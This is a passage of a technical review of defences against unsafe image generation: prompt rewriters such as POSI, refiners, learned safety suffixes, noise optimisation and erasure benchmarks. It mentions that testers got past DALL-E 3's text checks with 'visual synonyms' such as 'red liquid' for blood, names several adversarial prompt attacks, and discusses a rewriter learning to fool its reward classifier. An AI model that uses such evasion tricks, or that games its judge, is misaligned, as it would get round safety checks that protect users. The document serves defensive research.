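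The drift penalty is unlikely to reverse this result. If the new model gives both rewrites the same probability as the first-stage model did, each loses 0.02 and the gap stays the same. To cancel its lead, the meadow rewrite would have to become about 56 times as likely as it was under the first-stage model. If the formula included the logarithm, the penalty for that change would be smaller.

An earlier rewriter gave fidelity much more weight. *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) trained a language model to make prompts produce more attractive images, with a relevance term of

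$$\min(20\,f_{\text{CLIP}} - 5.6,\; 0)$$

This term is zero when the similarity is at least 0.28 and falls steeply as the similarity drops below that. In the example, it would be zero for the soldier and −2.6 for the meadow. If it replaced POSI's fidelity term, the soldier would score higher than the meadow, 3.50 to 2.15.

### Why fidelity has a cap

CLIP compares the image with the original prompt, including its unsafe part, so a picture that shows the bleeding wound can get a higher fidelity score than one that leaves it out. Unmodified Stable Diffusion averages about 0.3 on I2P, so a cap of 0.31 rewards the rewriter for roughly matching the original model's fidelity but not for exceeding it. Wu and colleagues found that too much text alignment made training very unstable and made the rewriter worse at suppressing inappropriate images.

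It is hard to see from the formula why the cap would matter so much. Without it, raising the similarity from 0.31 to 0.35 would add 0.04 to the reward, as much as lowering the Q16 score by 0.008. Wu and colleagues give no results without the cap, so its effect on the finished rewriter is unknown.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Wu and colleagues tested POSI on the 300 held-out I2P prompts and on 30 template prompts, which are fixed sentences that other researchers had filled with phrases likely to produce unsafe images. They generated ten images from each prompt. The first two columns of numbers show the inappropriate probability according to Q16 and NudeNet, and the last two show a second classifier's results.

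| Method | I2P | Templates | I2P, second classifier | Templates, second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 49% | 72% | 25% | 74% |
| First-stage model only | 38% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| POSI | 24% | 26% | 13% | 26% |
| Negative prompt | 27% | 44% | 17% | 58% |
| ESD | 24% | 70% | 14% | 72% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 18% | 26% | 13% | 36% |
| Negative prompt and POSI | 13% | 15% | 11% | 23% |
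| ESD and POSI | 24% | 32% | 13% | 25% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max, and POSI | 11% | 10% | 12% | 19% |

On I2P, POSI halved the inappropriate probability, which put it level with ESD and slightly ahead of the negative prompt. The Max setting of Safe Latent Diffusion did better. On the templates, POSI matched Max and did far better than the negative prompt and ESD. With only 30 templates, small differences mean little, but the 18-percentage-point gap between POSI and the negative prompt is probably real.

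Reinforcement learning contributed more than imitating GPT-3.5. Imitation, the first stage, lowered the figure on I2P by 11 points, and reinforcement learning lowered it by another 14. Reinforcement learning reduced the average Q16 score from 0.32 to 0.22, which adds 0.53 to the reward, more than the fidelity term can contribute in total.

POSI also combines well with methods that act on guidance, since it changes the prompt rather than the sampling. Using it with the negative prompt roughly halved the probability of inappropriate images on I2P and cut it by two thirds on the templates. Adding POSI to ESD made no difference on I2P.

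These percentages are higher than those in the Safe Latent Diffusion paper, where the Max setting scored 9%. One likely reason is that Schramowski and colleagues counted only NudeNet's detections of exposed genitalia, while Wu and colleagues also counted breasts, buttocks, armpits and bellies. Under the wider rule, an image of a person in a bikini can count as inappropriate.

### When the reward is also the judge

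Q16 supplied the reward and was also part of the evaluation. The rewriter could therefore learn to produce images that Q16 misclassifies, which would improve its score without making the images safer.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that much of the improvement is real. The first comes from NudeNet, which played no part in the reward. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which tests image safety classifiers on about 10,000 labelled images, lists sexual content as something Q16 does not cover. Yet for POSI's sexual prompts, the combined inappropriate probability fell from 63% without protection to 50% with the first-stage model and 26% after reinforcement learning. The average Q16 score on these prompts was only 0.26 even without protection, so NudeNet presumably accounts for most of the fall.

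Wu and colleagues added a second classifier, the Multi-Headed Safety Classifier, because of this problem. With this classifier too, POSI roughly halved the share of I2P images judged inappropriate, from 25% to 13%. On the templates, POSI's lead over the negative prompt was larger with this classifier than with Q16 and NudeNet.

However, the second check covers only 150 of the 300 prompts in the I2P test set. According to Qu and colleagues, the classifier does not cover harassment, self-harm or illegal activity, which make up the other 150. The table compares the two judges on the three categories that the classifier covers.

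| Category | Judge | Unprotected | POSI | Negative prompt | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Q16 and NudeNet | 63% | 26% | 39% | 27% |
| Sexual | Second classifier | 48% | 19% | 26% | 18% |
| Shocking | Q16 and NudeNet | 60% | 29% | 36% | 29% |
| Shocking | Second classifier | 26% | 11% | 18% | 17% |
| Violence | Q16 and NudeNet | 43% | 17% | 23% | 24% |
| Violence | Second classifier | 27% | 20% | 24% | 21% |

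The judges agree fairly well about sexual and shocking content. For violence, POSI's reduction is 60% according to Q16 and NudeNet but only 26% according to the second classifier. POSI may have learned to satisfy Q16 here, or the second classifier may simply be poor at recognising violence. Its F1 score for violence in *UnsafeBench* was 0.43, compared with 0.65 for Q16. (F1 combines the share of unsafe images that a classifier finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

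Neither judge is very accurate overall. Q16 and NudeNet together had an F1 score of 0.665 in *UnsafeBench*. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), the second classifier matched human labels on 73.5% of 400 generated images, while a moderation API matched them on 89.2%. The two judges may also share some errors because both Q16 and the second classifier use CLIP features, although Q16 was trained on real photographs and the second classifier on AI-generated images.

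A cleaner design would evaluate safety with a classifier that wasn't used in training. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) train a controller that adjusts the guidance during generation. Their safety reward combines NudeNet with OpenAI's moderation API, which leaves Q16 available for independent evaluation.

### Whether the comparison with ESD is fair

The most striking difference is on the templates, where ESD lowered the inappropriate probability only from 72% to 70%. The second classifier gave almost the same figures, so the small drop is not due to the choice of Q16 as the classifier.

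Wu and colleagues trained a single ESD model on the 20-term list from Safe Latent Diffusion, written as one long phrase, so ESD had to erase all 20 kinds of content through a single text embedding.

The long phrase is still a reasonable choice for I2P, because Gandikota and colleagues, who developed ESD, tried it. In their results, the average inappropriate probability over the same six categories was about 20% for a model trained on the phrase and 29% for one trained on "nudity" alone. But both models used $\eta = 1$, the weakest strength tested. With $\eta = 10$, training on "nudity" alone lowered the average to 18%. Wu and colleagues also used $\eta = 1$, so their comparison is with a mild version of ESD.

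The phrase can't fully explain the template result, because the negative prompt contained the same 20 terms and lowered the figure to 44%. ESD learns only from images it generates for the phrase, and these may look quite different from what the templates describe. Wu and colleagues didn't test separate ESD models for each category or a higher $\eta$, either of which would show how much of the gap comes from the training set-up.

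POSI had an advantage on I2P because it trained on 4,403 prompts from the same collection as the test prompts, written by similar users and gathered with the same keywords. The negative prompt, ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion received only the list of terms. The templates are therefore better evidence of how POSI handles unfamiliar prompts, and it did well on them.

### Other image models

POSI's output is ordinary English, so it can be used as a prompt for any image model. Wu and colleagues trained POSI only with Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested it on two later versions without further training.

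| Model and method | I2P | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, unprotected | 45% | 86% |
| First-stage model only | 37% | not reported |
| POSI | 25% | 33% |
| Negative prompt | 24% | 48% |
| Negative prompt and POSI | 12% | 12% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, unprotected | 43% | 81% |
| First-stage model only | 35% | not reported |
| POSI | 23% | 28% |
| Negative prompt | 22% | 43% |
| Negative prompt and POSI | 11% | 9% |

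Stable Diffusion 2.0 has a different text encoder and training set, so this is a fair test of transfer. Reinforcement learning gained 12 points on I2P on both versions, close to the 14 points on version 1.4. POSI therefore seems to have learned which wordings produce safer pictures in general rather than the peculiarities of one model. However, it beat a plain negative prompt only on the templates, not on I2P.

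There is much less evidence for closed models. Wu and colleagues wrote 20 prompts that both DALL-E 3 and Midjourney refused. DALL-E 3 accepted 18 of the rewritten prompts and Midjourney accepted 19. Adversarial prompts can also pass the services' filters, so acceptance alone doesn't show that the resulting images were safe. Wu and colleagues showed a few example images but didn't otherwise report how safe the images were.

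### What the rewrites lose

Wu and colleagues measured fidelity with BLIP, another model that can compare images with text. Adding POSI to the guidance-based methods lowered the similarity between the images and the original prompts by 12% on average. Some loss is unavoidable because the original prompts describe unsafe content. The average doesn't show whether the drop came from removing that content or from losing harmless parts of the request.

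The published examples contain both kinds of loss. A grizzly bear with a mounted minigun becomes a gentle bear with a mounted toy, which keeps the basic idea. An armed robbery seen by a shop's cat becomes a friendly interaction with the cat. In a prompt for an Impressionist painting of terrifying aliens at a Victorian ballet, POSI replaces the aliens with "mysterious figures", but it also makes two safe details vaguer, turning the ballet into "a human performance" and the Victorian era into "a vintage setting".

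Other rewrites drop much of what the user requested. The rewrite of a prompt for a wine bottle and a skull made of smoke removes the skull, the smoke and the named artist, and keeps only a beautiful bottle "inspired by a fairytale". A prompt for a disturbing portrait becomes "Soaring into enlightenment, charcoal drawing, sketch." These are real counterparts of the sunny meadow, and the reward does little to discourage them.

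POSI also tends to replace dark emotions with cheerful ones. In its rewrites, a screaming mouth becomes one "expressing joy", and a woman crying beside her dead husband embraces him "in a tender moment". Grief is not inappropriate content, and these rewrites would be useless to someone illustrating a tragedy.

Wu and colleagues trained and tested POSI only on prompts from collections of unsafe prompts. They do not report how often it changes harmless prompts. A provider that ran it on every request would need to know this, especially since the first-stage examples include edits to harmless prompts such as the bad apple prompt. Editing only flagged prompts, as CGCE does, would reduce unwanted edits, but unsafe prompts that were not flagged would go through unedited.

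### Adversarial prompts

Neither I2P nor the templates contain adversarial prompts, meaning prompts optimised to defeat a defence. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) classes POSI as a protection against malicious prompts but not adversarial ones. It contrasts POSI with GuardT2I, which translates ungrammatical adversarial prompts into natural language and checks the translation with a blocklist and a classifier.

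Sakurai, Yan and Xu (2026) provide the closest available test in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates*. They asked GPT-4o mini, rather than the trained rewriter, to rewrite each prompt, with no fine-tuning and no reward from images. The table shows how often NudeNet still found nudity in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk |
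|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 72.8% | 62.0% | 48.4% | 57.0% |
| Rewriting by GPT-4o mini | 64.6% | 25.3% | 30.1% | 40.1% |
| SAFREE | 54.4% | 25.3% | 28.4% | 22.5% |
| ESD | 34.7% | 16.5% | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| MACE | 6.8% | 8.9% | 7.0% | 8.5% |

Rewriting helped a good deal against Ring-A-Bell but hardly at all against P4D. ESD did better on all four sets, and MACE did much better still. This reverses the ranking on POSI's templates, but the results are not directly comparable because the rewriter and the kind of prompt both differed. Rewriting had a better FID than ESD on harmless captions (25 compared with 44).

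On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the same rewriting lowered the figure for P4D from 44.8% to 23.1% and for Ring-A-Bell from 54.4% to 15.1%. With SAFREE, the figures were 21.7% and 30.3%. Sakurai and colleagues also used rewriting to suppress ten cartoon and game characters, such as Mickey Mouse. GPT-4o mini, this time as the judge, recognised the target character in 8.5% of images, down from 83.5%. But recognition of characters that should have remained also fell, from 84% to 64%.

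The trained POSI might do better than this stand-in, since reinforcement learning clearly improved on the first-stage model. It might also do worse, because LLaMA was trained on ordinary users' prompts, which didn't include the odd strings that many attacks produce. None of the four attack sets targets a rewriter, but an attacker who knew about POSI could search for prompts whose rewrites still lead to unsafe images, and POSI doesn't check the finished image. Later rewriters such as *DiSCO* (2026) address this problem, using prompts that have already produced an unsafe image despite a defence.

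## Rewriting after seeing the image, and learned safety suffixes

Once in use, POSI works only from the prompt, and a harmless prompt can still produce an unwanted image. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), an early version of DALL-E 3 occasionally produced suggestive images from a prompt about someone enjoying a picnic in the park. A text-only rewriter has nothing to remove from such a prompt. It may also change an alarming prompt that would have produced a safe image.

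### Iterative Prompt Refinement

Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, let the rewriter see the picture. Their refiner is a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. It works in a loop with the image generator:

1. The generator makes an image from the user's prompt.
2. The refiner examines the prompt and the image. It either answers "keep", which ends the process, or writes a new prompt.
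3. The generator makes an image from the new prompt, and the refiner examines that one, up to a fixed number of revisions.

In the general design, the refiner receives every earlier prompt and image. The version that Jeon and colleagues trained receives only the original prompt and the latest image. Training it therefore takes much less compute, but the refiner has no record of which revisions have already failed. If the process reaches its limit, it returns the last image without checking it.

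The training data comes from 3,390 I2P prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 made an image from each, and GPT-4.1 looked at the prompt and the image and answered with "keep" or a cleaner prompt. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 3 billion parameters, learned to give the same answers. Reinforcement learning on 842 of the examples then rewarded each decision with

$$R(p_0, i') - R(p_0, i) + \alpha k$$

Here $p_0$ is the original prompt, $i$ is the current image, $i'$ is the next one, and $k$ is 1 if the refiner keeps the image and 0 otherwise. $R$ is 1 minus the Q16 score, plus a weighted CLIP similarity between the image and $p_0$.

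The refiner learns from this reward when to stop. Keeping an image earns $\alpha = 0.3$, so revising is better only if it is expected to improve $R$ by more than 0.3. Ignoring fidelity, an image with a Q16 score of 0.25 can't improve by that much, so the refiner should keep it. An image with a score of 0.8 is worth revising if the next one is likely to score below 0.5.

In practice, the refiner rarely kept anything. Q16 and NudeNet flagged 49% of the unprotected images on the I2P test prompts, so about half needed no change by that standard. The refiner kept only 8% of them, and a larger version with 7 billion parameters kept 37%.

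The table shows the inappropriate probability on Stable Diffusion 1.4, measured with the same test set-up and second classifier as for POSI. It also shows the BLIP score, which measures fidelity to the original I2P prompts.

| Method | I2P | Templates | I2P, second classifier | Templates, second classifier | BLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 49% | 72% | 25% | 74% | – |
| POSI | 24% | 26% | 13% | 26% | 0.230 |
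| Refiner, one revision | 18% | 23% | 14% | 20% | 0.233 |
| Refiner, up to three revisions | 13% | 18% | 11% | 20% | 0.212 |
| Larger refiner, one revision | 19% | – | – | – | 0.245 |
| Larger refiner, up to three revisions | 16% | – | – | – | 0.239 |

The refiner's lead over POSI on I2P nearly disappears when images are scored by the second classifier, which wasn't used to train the refiner. Its lead on the templates is more convincing, but it was small on Stable Diffusion 2.0, where 31% of template images were still inappropriate after three revisions, compared with 33% for POSI. The larger refiner seems the better choice for users, since it stays closer to the request and is only slightly less safe.

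Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the loop adds computation to generation, but they report only the training time, about two and a half hours on an A100 graphics card. Estimating roughly from the share of prompts on which each refiner stopped early, the small refiner would need about 3.7 images per I2P prompt and the larger one about 2.0 with up to three revisions, plus the time to run the refiner.

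### PromptSan

*NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PromptSan, a method with two variants that uses a small text classifier to decide which prompts need changing.

PromptSan-Modify resembles CGCE but changes fewer tokens. When the classifier flags a prompt, PromptSan-Modify calculates how strongly each token's vector affects the classifier's output. It then moves only the most influential tokens' vectors, in ten small steps, in the direction that makes the classifier rate the prompt as safer.

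PromptSan-Suffix leaves the user's words unchanged and appends 20 learned vectors to a flagged prompt. The vectors start out random and are trained for 15 rounds. In each round, Stable Diffusion generates images from harmful prompts with the suffix attached, and an image classifier's gradient identifies the ten vectors that most affect the classifier's output. The text classifier alone then guides 100 updates to those ten vectors. Each category of harmful content has its own suffix.

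On I2P, NudeNet detected 659 exposed body parts in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. PromptSan-Modify reduced this to 43 and PromptSan-Suffix to 38, compared with 77 for MACE, 79 for ESD-u and 371 for UCE. However, the PromptSan results use the best settings that Xie and colleagues found on the same benchmark. Updating all 20 suffix vectors instead of ten left 81 detections, and changing a larger share of the tokens in PromptSan-Modify left between 70 and 92. With those settings, PromptSan would have performed about as well as MACE and ESD-u.

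Appending the suffix and then running PromptSan-Modify removed less nudity than either variant alone, possibly because the suffix causes the text classifier to misclassify the original prompt. That possibility is a reason for caution about the suffix, which was trained partly to pass the text classifier. Xie and colleagues did not test either variant with adversarial prompts.

### PromptGuard

*PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) appends a learned suffix to every user's prompt, including harmless ones, so it needs no classifier to decide when to act. The suffix is a soft prompt, made of vectors that correspond to no real words. It has four invented words, one each for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content, which the software adds to the text encoder's vocabulary.

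Because the suffix comes after the user's words, it can't change their embeddings in CLIP's encoder. It can affect the image only through its own embeddings and the end-of-text embeddings that follow it.

Each invented word learns from pairs of images, an unsafe one and a safer version of it. An editing technique called SDEdit makes the safer version by adding noise to the unsafe image and regenerating it with a harmless prompt, such as "Fully dressed person, safe for work." For an unsafe prompt, training minimises a loss that amounts to

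$$-\lambda\,\ell_{\text{unsafe}} + (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{safe}}$$

where each $\ell$ is the network's error in predicting the noise added to that image. Minimising the loss makes the network worse at producing the unsafe image and better at producing the safe one. Training also includes 200 harmless prompts with the ordinary loss, to protect normal use. The network's weights stay fixed, and only the vector for the invented word changes.

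A larger $\lambda$ suppresses unsafe images more strongly. For sexual content, raising it from 0.4 to 0.7 lowered the share of unsafe images from 12% to 3.5%, but also lowered the CLIP score on harmless captions from 26.3 to 23.8.

With all four words, the average share of unsafe images from ordinary harmful prompts was 5.8% when measured with the Multi-Headed Safety Classifier and 6.2% with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model. The CLIP score on harmless captions was 25.96, compared with 26.52 without protection and 25.00 for POSI. Yuan and colleagues also tested two attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of them, SneakyPrompt, replaces words in a prompt with real or invented ones until it gets past a safety filter. The table gives the share of unsafe images.

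| Method | MMA-Diffusion | SneakyPrompt, real words | SneakyPrompt, invented words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 82.9% | 52.3% | 46.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 55.8% | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| POSI | 29.2% | 31.7% | 25.1% |
| UCE | 11.1% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| PromptGuard | 5.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% |

PromptGuard did best, with UCE close behind. But UCE let through only 11% of MMA-Diffusion attacks here, compared with 87% in the tests of SAFREE, so the choice of concepts to erase and the classifier that judges the images must matter a great deal. The MMA-Diffusion prompts also weren't designed to defeat PromptGuard.

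A test with self-harm as a fifth category suggests that the invented words are less specialised than their labels imply. Without protection, 44.5% of images were unsafe. The original four words lowered this to 14.5%, although none of them was trained on self-harm images. A new word trained for self-harm lowered it only to 23.5% by itself, and using all five lowered it to 10.3%.

The suffix adds almost no time: generating an image takes 1.39 seconds with it and 1.38 without. POSI took 6.15 seconds because it runs a language model first. Yuan and colleagues also list 6.03 seconds for UCE but acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, since UCE used slower software.

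### GPT-4o, a negative prompt and UCE side by side

*Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compared several simple defences with its own method on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The comparison used 331 of the hardest I2P prompts, which produce inappropriate images more than 90% of the time. Each simple defence generated ten images per prompt, and only the safest one counted. Q16 and a panel of four vision-language models evaluated the images, and the panel rejected an image if at least two of its models classified it as inappropriate.

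| Method | Inappropriate, Q16 | Inappropriate, panel | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 43% | 31% | 27.3 |
| Rewriting by GPT-4o | 5% | 9% | 18.3 |
| Negative prompt | 17% | 9% | 25.6 |
| UCE | 80% | 25% | 20.6 |
| Prompt-Noise Optimization, large steps | 1% | 5% | 23.9 |
| Prompt-Noise Optimization, small steps | 12% | 8% | 25.8 |

According to the panel, GPT-4o's rewriting and the negative prompt were equally safe, but the rewriting lost far more of the original request. GPT-4o's 5% on Q16 is doubtful, because the paper's breakdown by category gives it between 18% and 52%. UCE had to erase all 20 terms from Safe Latent Diffusion's list at once. Its low CLIP score suggests this damaged the images, which may also be why they scored worse on Q16 than the unprotected ones.

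Prompt-Noise Optimization generates an image, scores it with Q16 and follows the gradient back through the entire generation process. It uses the gradient to adjust the text embedding, the random starting latent and the fresh noise that the sampler adds at each step. A penalty keeps the latent and the added noise close to what random sampling would produce. The method repeats this cycle until the image passes or it reaches 25 rounds.

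Adjusting the embedding alone lowered the Q16 figure to 3% but reduced the CLIP score to 20.8. Adjusting the noise alone kept the CLIP score at 26.7 but left 20% of images inappropriate. Adjusting both gave a Q16 figure of 1% and a CLIP score of 23.9, and took an average of 7 rounds, compared with 13 for the embedding alone. Peng and colleagues explain that the embedding mostly controls what the image shows, while the noise controls how it looks. If changing the noise provides part of the improvement, the embedding can stay closer to the user's prompt.

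Some of this benefit may come from a simpler step, in which the method tries five random noises before optimising and starts from the one that produces the safest image. Without this step, the CLIP score was only 19.5, even when the method adjusted both the embedding and the noise.

The Q16 figures also overstate the method's advantage over a negative prompt, because Q16 guides the optimisation. With small steps, the method was only slightly better than the negative prompt on the panel's judgements and the CLIP score. Its lead was clearer on 50 adversarial prompts for violence from Ring-A-Bell, where the panel rejected 8% of its images, compared with 24% of UCE's and 36% of those made with a negative prompt. That test did not include GPT-4o's rewriting.

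More than 60% of the I2P prompts needed at most three rounds, which took under 20 seconds. The average time was similar to the time needed to generate ten ordinary images. If the first image passes, the method adds almost no time. Memory use rose from about 8 to 13 gigabytes on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 35 to 68 on FLUX.

### What each method needs from the image model

| Method | To prepare it | To use it |
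|---|---|---|
| Iterative Prompt Refinement | Images from a generator | Images, and the ability to send new prompts |
| PromptSan-Modify | The text encoder's output | Access to the text embedding |
| PromptSan-Suffix | Gradients through the generator | Access to the text embedding |
| PromptGuard | Gradients through the U-Net | Access to the encoder's vocabulary |
| Prompt-Noise Optimization | No training | Gradients through the whole generation process |

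Of these methods, only Iterative Prompt Refinement can work from outside a closed service. Jeon and colleagues tried it with DALL-E 3 but published only example pictures. The two learned suffixes are vectors for a specific text encoder, so a provider that switches to a model with a different encoder has to retrain them.

### Prompt rewriting in deployed products

When OpenAI added DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT in October 2023, GPT-4 wrote the prompts the image model received. According to the system card, the rewriting adds detail to vague requests and enforces policy. It removes the names of public figures, describes branded objects generically and specifies attributes of people the user didn't describe. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reports that the instructions also cover the names of artists who lived in the last 100 years.

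Rewriting is one of several safeguards. ChatGPT can refuse a request, classifiers and blocklists check the text, and another classifier checks the finished image. Testers of early versions got around the text checks with what OpenAI calls visual synonyms, such as "red liquid" for blood.

When OpenAI's classifier flags a suggestive image that nobody requested, the system reruns the prompt unchanged and uses the classifier to steer the sampling away from such content. On prompts chosen to provoke these images, the launch version produced them 0.7% of the time. This figure covers the whole system, so it does not show how much the rewriting contributed.

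The card says that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning or introduce biases. Early versions sometimes added people to a scene or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. OpenAI also tested a second round of rewriting by another language model. This raised an internal score for how well prompts followed OpenAI's guidelines from 64 to 75 with GPT-4 and to 77 with a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. OpenAI launched without the second round, citing speed, performance and user experience.

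OpenAI's later documents give less detail about rewriting. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can search the web and reason from a basic prompt to a finished image, which gives the system much more room to reinterpret a request. The introduction to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) says the core safeguards share the foundations of those in Images 2.0, with some additions, and does not mention rewriting. The launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, refers to "checks on prompts and images", which could mean blocking, rewriting or both. Neither the introduction nor the announcement discloses how often the system changes a user's words for safety, or how many unwanted images this prevents. OpenAI has since published a card for Images 2.6, which its *Deployment safety* page describes as covering capabilities, safety evaluations,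 safeguards and image provenance.

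## Benchmarks that test text-side methods beside weight edits

Most comparisons so far come from papers that introduce a text-side method, and the method's developers chose the prompts, the settings and usually the judge. Those choices can change the ranking. SAFREE mostly beat the weight edit RECE in tests by SAFREE's developers, but mostly lost to RECE in two later papers by other teams.

Independent evidence on text-side methods is scarce. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) and *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues), broad benchmarks of concept removal presented at the 2026 computer vision conferences CVPR and WACV, test only weight edits. The independent results for text-side methods come from 2026 papers that propose their own methods and run SAFREE or Safe Latent Diffusion for comparison. Each paper's own method ranks at or near the top of its tables, so the useful comparisons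 are between methods that other teams invented. None of these papers tests a plain negative prompt, POSI or CGCE.

### What each comparison includes

Two of the new methods are weight edits. *ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion with reinforcement learning. The model generates images from prompts such as "nudity", and the reward rises when a classifier rates an image as safe and when the image still matches its own caption with the explicit words removed. Training takes 12 GPU hours. *TEA* retrains the text encoder against a small network trained to distinguish prompts containing the target concept from similar harmless ones. This takes 250 pairs of prompts and about five seconds.

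The other two methods leave the stored weights alone but act inside the image network, so they are not text-side methods either. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ActErase*, record the network's internal activations for prompts with and without the target. A mask $M$ marks the activations that the target raises most, and generation then uses

$$M \odot x_{\text{safe}} + (1-M) \odot x$$

where $x$ is the current activation and $x_{\text{safe}}$ the average from the harmless prompts.

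In *Not All Steps Matter*, Bandara, Kumari and Cheung (2026) apply SVD to the cross-attention matrices that carry text into the image and weaken the directions most closely tied to the target. An earlier method, Spectral Nullification, deletes these directions at every step. The new version, TASN, removes a share $E(t)/\max E$ of them at step $t$, where $E(t)$ measures how strongly the target affects the cross-attention output at that step.

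| Source | Target concepts | Stable Diffusion version | Text-side methods | Weight edits from other teams | Judge or measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 styles, 30 logos, 7 kinds of inappropriate content | 1.4 and 2.1 | None | 5 | Different classifiers for each domain |
| Weng and colleagues | 10 objects | 1.4 | None | 3 | Share of images that reproduce the object |
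| Sun and colleagues | Inappropriate content, 3 styles, 10 objects | Mainly 1.5 | None | 5 | NudeNet, Q16, image classifiers |
| Han and Li | Inappropriate content, styles, objects | Mainly 1.4 | Safe Latent Diffusion, SAFREE | 8 | NudeNet (threshold 0.6), Q16 |
| *TEA* | Nudity, 2 styles, up to 10 celebrities | 1.4 and 3.5 | Safe Latent Diffusion, SAFREE | 8 | NudeNet (0.6, or 0.45 for MMA-Diffusion) |
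| Bandara and colleagues | Nudity, plus 36 assorted concepts | Mainly 1.4 | Safe Latent Diffusion, SAFREE | 8 | NudeNet (0.6), CLIP |

AdaVD, which removes the target concept from cross-attention values during generation, is the closest method to a text-side one in Sun and colleagues' tables. On I2P, its images contained 582 exposed body parts, compared with 665 for the unprotected model. On ordinary COCO captions, its CLIP score was 15.0, down from 31.4. A score that low means the images had little to do with their captions, so the AdaVD baseline may not have been working properly.

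### Explicit prompts

In the easiest test, the prompt names the erased concept. Wei and colleagues generated 30 images for each prompt and checked them with a classifier. The table gives their results for objects on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first four columns show how often the classifier still found the erased object, and the last two show how often it found other objects that should have remained.

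| Method | Name | Synonym | Short description | Long description | Random other objects | Similar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 94% | 59% | 71% | 77% | 94% | 95% |
| Concept Ablation | 84% | 59% | 74% | 79% | 94% | 94% |
| ESD | 10% | 18% | 32% | 38% | 88% | 75% |
| UCE | 17% | 20% | 22% | 26% | 93% | 86% |
| MACE | 1% | 10% | 24% | 30% | 92% | 79% |

MACE almost eliminated objects that the prompt named, while Concept Ablation hardly worked. Forget-Me-Not, which Wei and colleagues ran on Stable Diffusion 2.1, had no effect on objects.

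The closest independent test of a text-side method on explicit prompts is *TEA*'s celebrity experiment, which suppressed one, five or ten people at once. As the number grew, SAFREE left more of them recognisable. ESD and UCE instead increasingly spoiled images of 100 other celebrities. Some of ESD's success at suppression came from drawing no face at all. A detector found a face in only 66% to 74% of its images of the erased celebrities, compared with 90% to 94% for SAFREE and over 98% for UCE.

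Bandara and colleagues tested the Strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion on 36 concepts, with 20 prompts each. The target concept still appeared in 28% of images for content such as blood or weapons, 33% for objects and 44% for styles. They did not test any weight edits this way, so the results do not help rank the two kinds of method.

### Indirect prompts

Wei and colleagues also had ChatGPT describe each concept without naming it. It described a dog, for instance, as "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". According to the supplement to *EMMA*, four English speakers picked the right concept from five choices for 91% of the short descriptions and 93% of the long ones.

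All three edits that worked on names did worse on descriptions. MACE's performance fell the most, leaving the object in 30% of images from long descriptions compared with 1% when the prompt named it. UCE was less precise than MACE on names but slightly better on descriptions. This suggests that MACE scores almost perfectly on names partly because it blocks the word well.

The descriptions are less informative in other domains. Even the unedited model produced a recognisable celebrity from only 4% of the short descriptions, so high erasure scores there don't show that the edits worked. For inappropriate content, the judges flagged 39% of the unedited model's images from long descriptions and 29% to 35% after editing, a small improvement. However, ChatGPT was instructed to use "fully safe" wording, so some of the flagged images may be false alarms.

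It is unknown how well text-side methods would perform on these prompts. SAFREE would have to find words close to "dog" in a sentence about a loyal companion. A negative prompt doesn't depend on the user's wording and might work better.

I2P is the nearest available substitute, since its prompts come from real users who often got nudity without asking for it. Han and Li counted exposed body parts, including feet, bellies and armpits, on the full set. Those three make up almost half of the unprotected model's total, so the second column leaves them out. Bandara and colleagues report the share of images with nudity.

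| Method | All exposed parts | Without feet, bellies and armpits | Images with nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 810 | 435 | 25.0% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 220 (Max) | 59 (Max) | 2.3% (Strong) |
| SAFREE | 85 | 33 | 6.3% |
| Concept Ablation | 176 | 63 | 19.3% |
| ESD | 133 | 65 | 13.0% |
| UCE | not tested | not tested | 8.1% |
| RECE | 92 | 23 | 4.2% |
| MACE | 117 | 24 | 25.6% |

SAFREE beat ESD and Concept Ablation in every column. It also beat RECE and MACE on the full count of visible body parts, but only because those two left more feet, bellies and armpits visible. RECE and MACE did better than SAFREE on the parts that most people would call nudity. SAFREE is therefore competitive on ordinary prompts, though not the best method.

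It did less well on inappropriate content in general. Han and Li used a fine-tuned Q16 classifier, which flagged an average of 35% of the unprotected model's images across the seven I2P categories. SAFREE lowered this to 29%, Safe Latent Diffusion to 25%, ESD to 22% and MACE to 12%. But Han and Li describe the baselines as methods for removing nudity, so the test may not fairly measure how well they suppress hate or self-harm.

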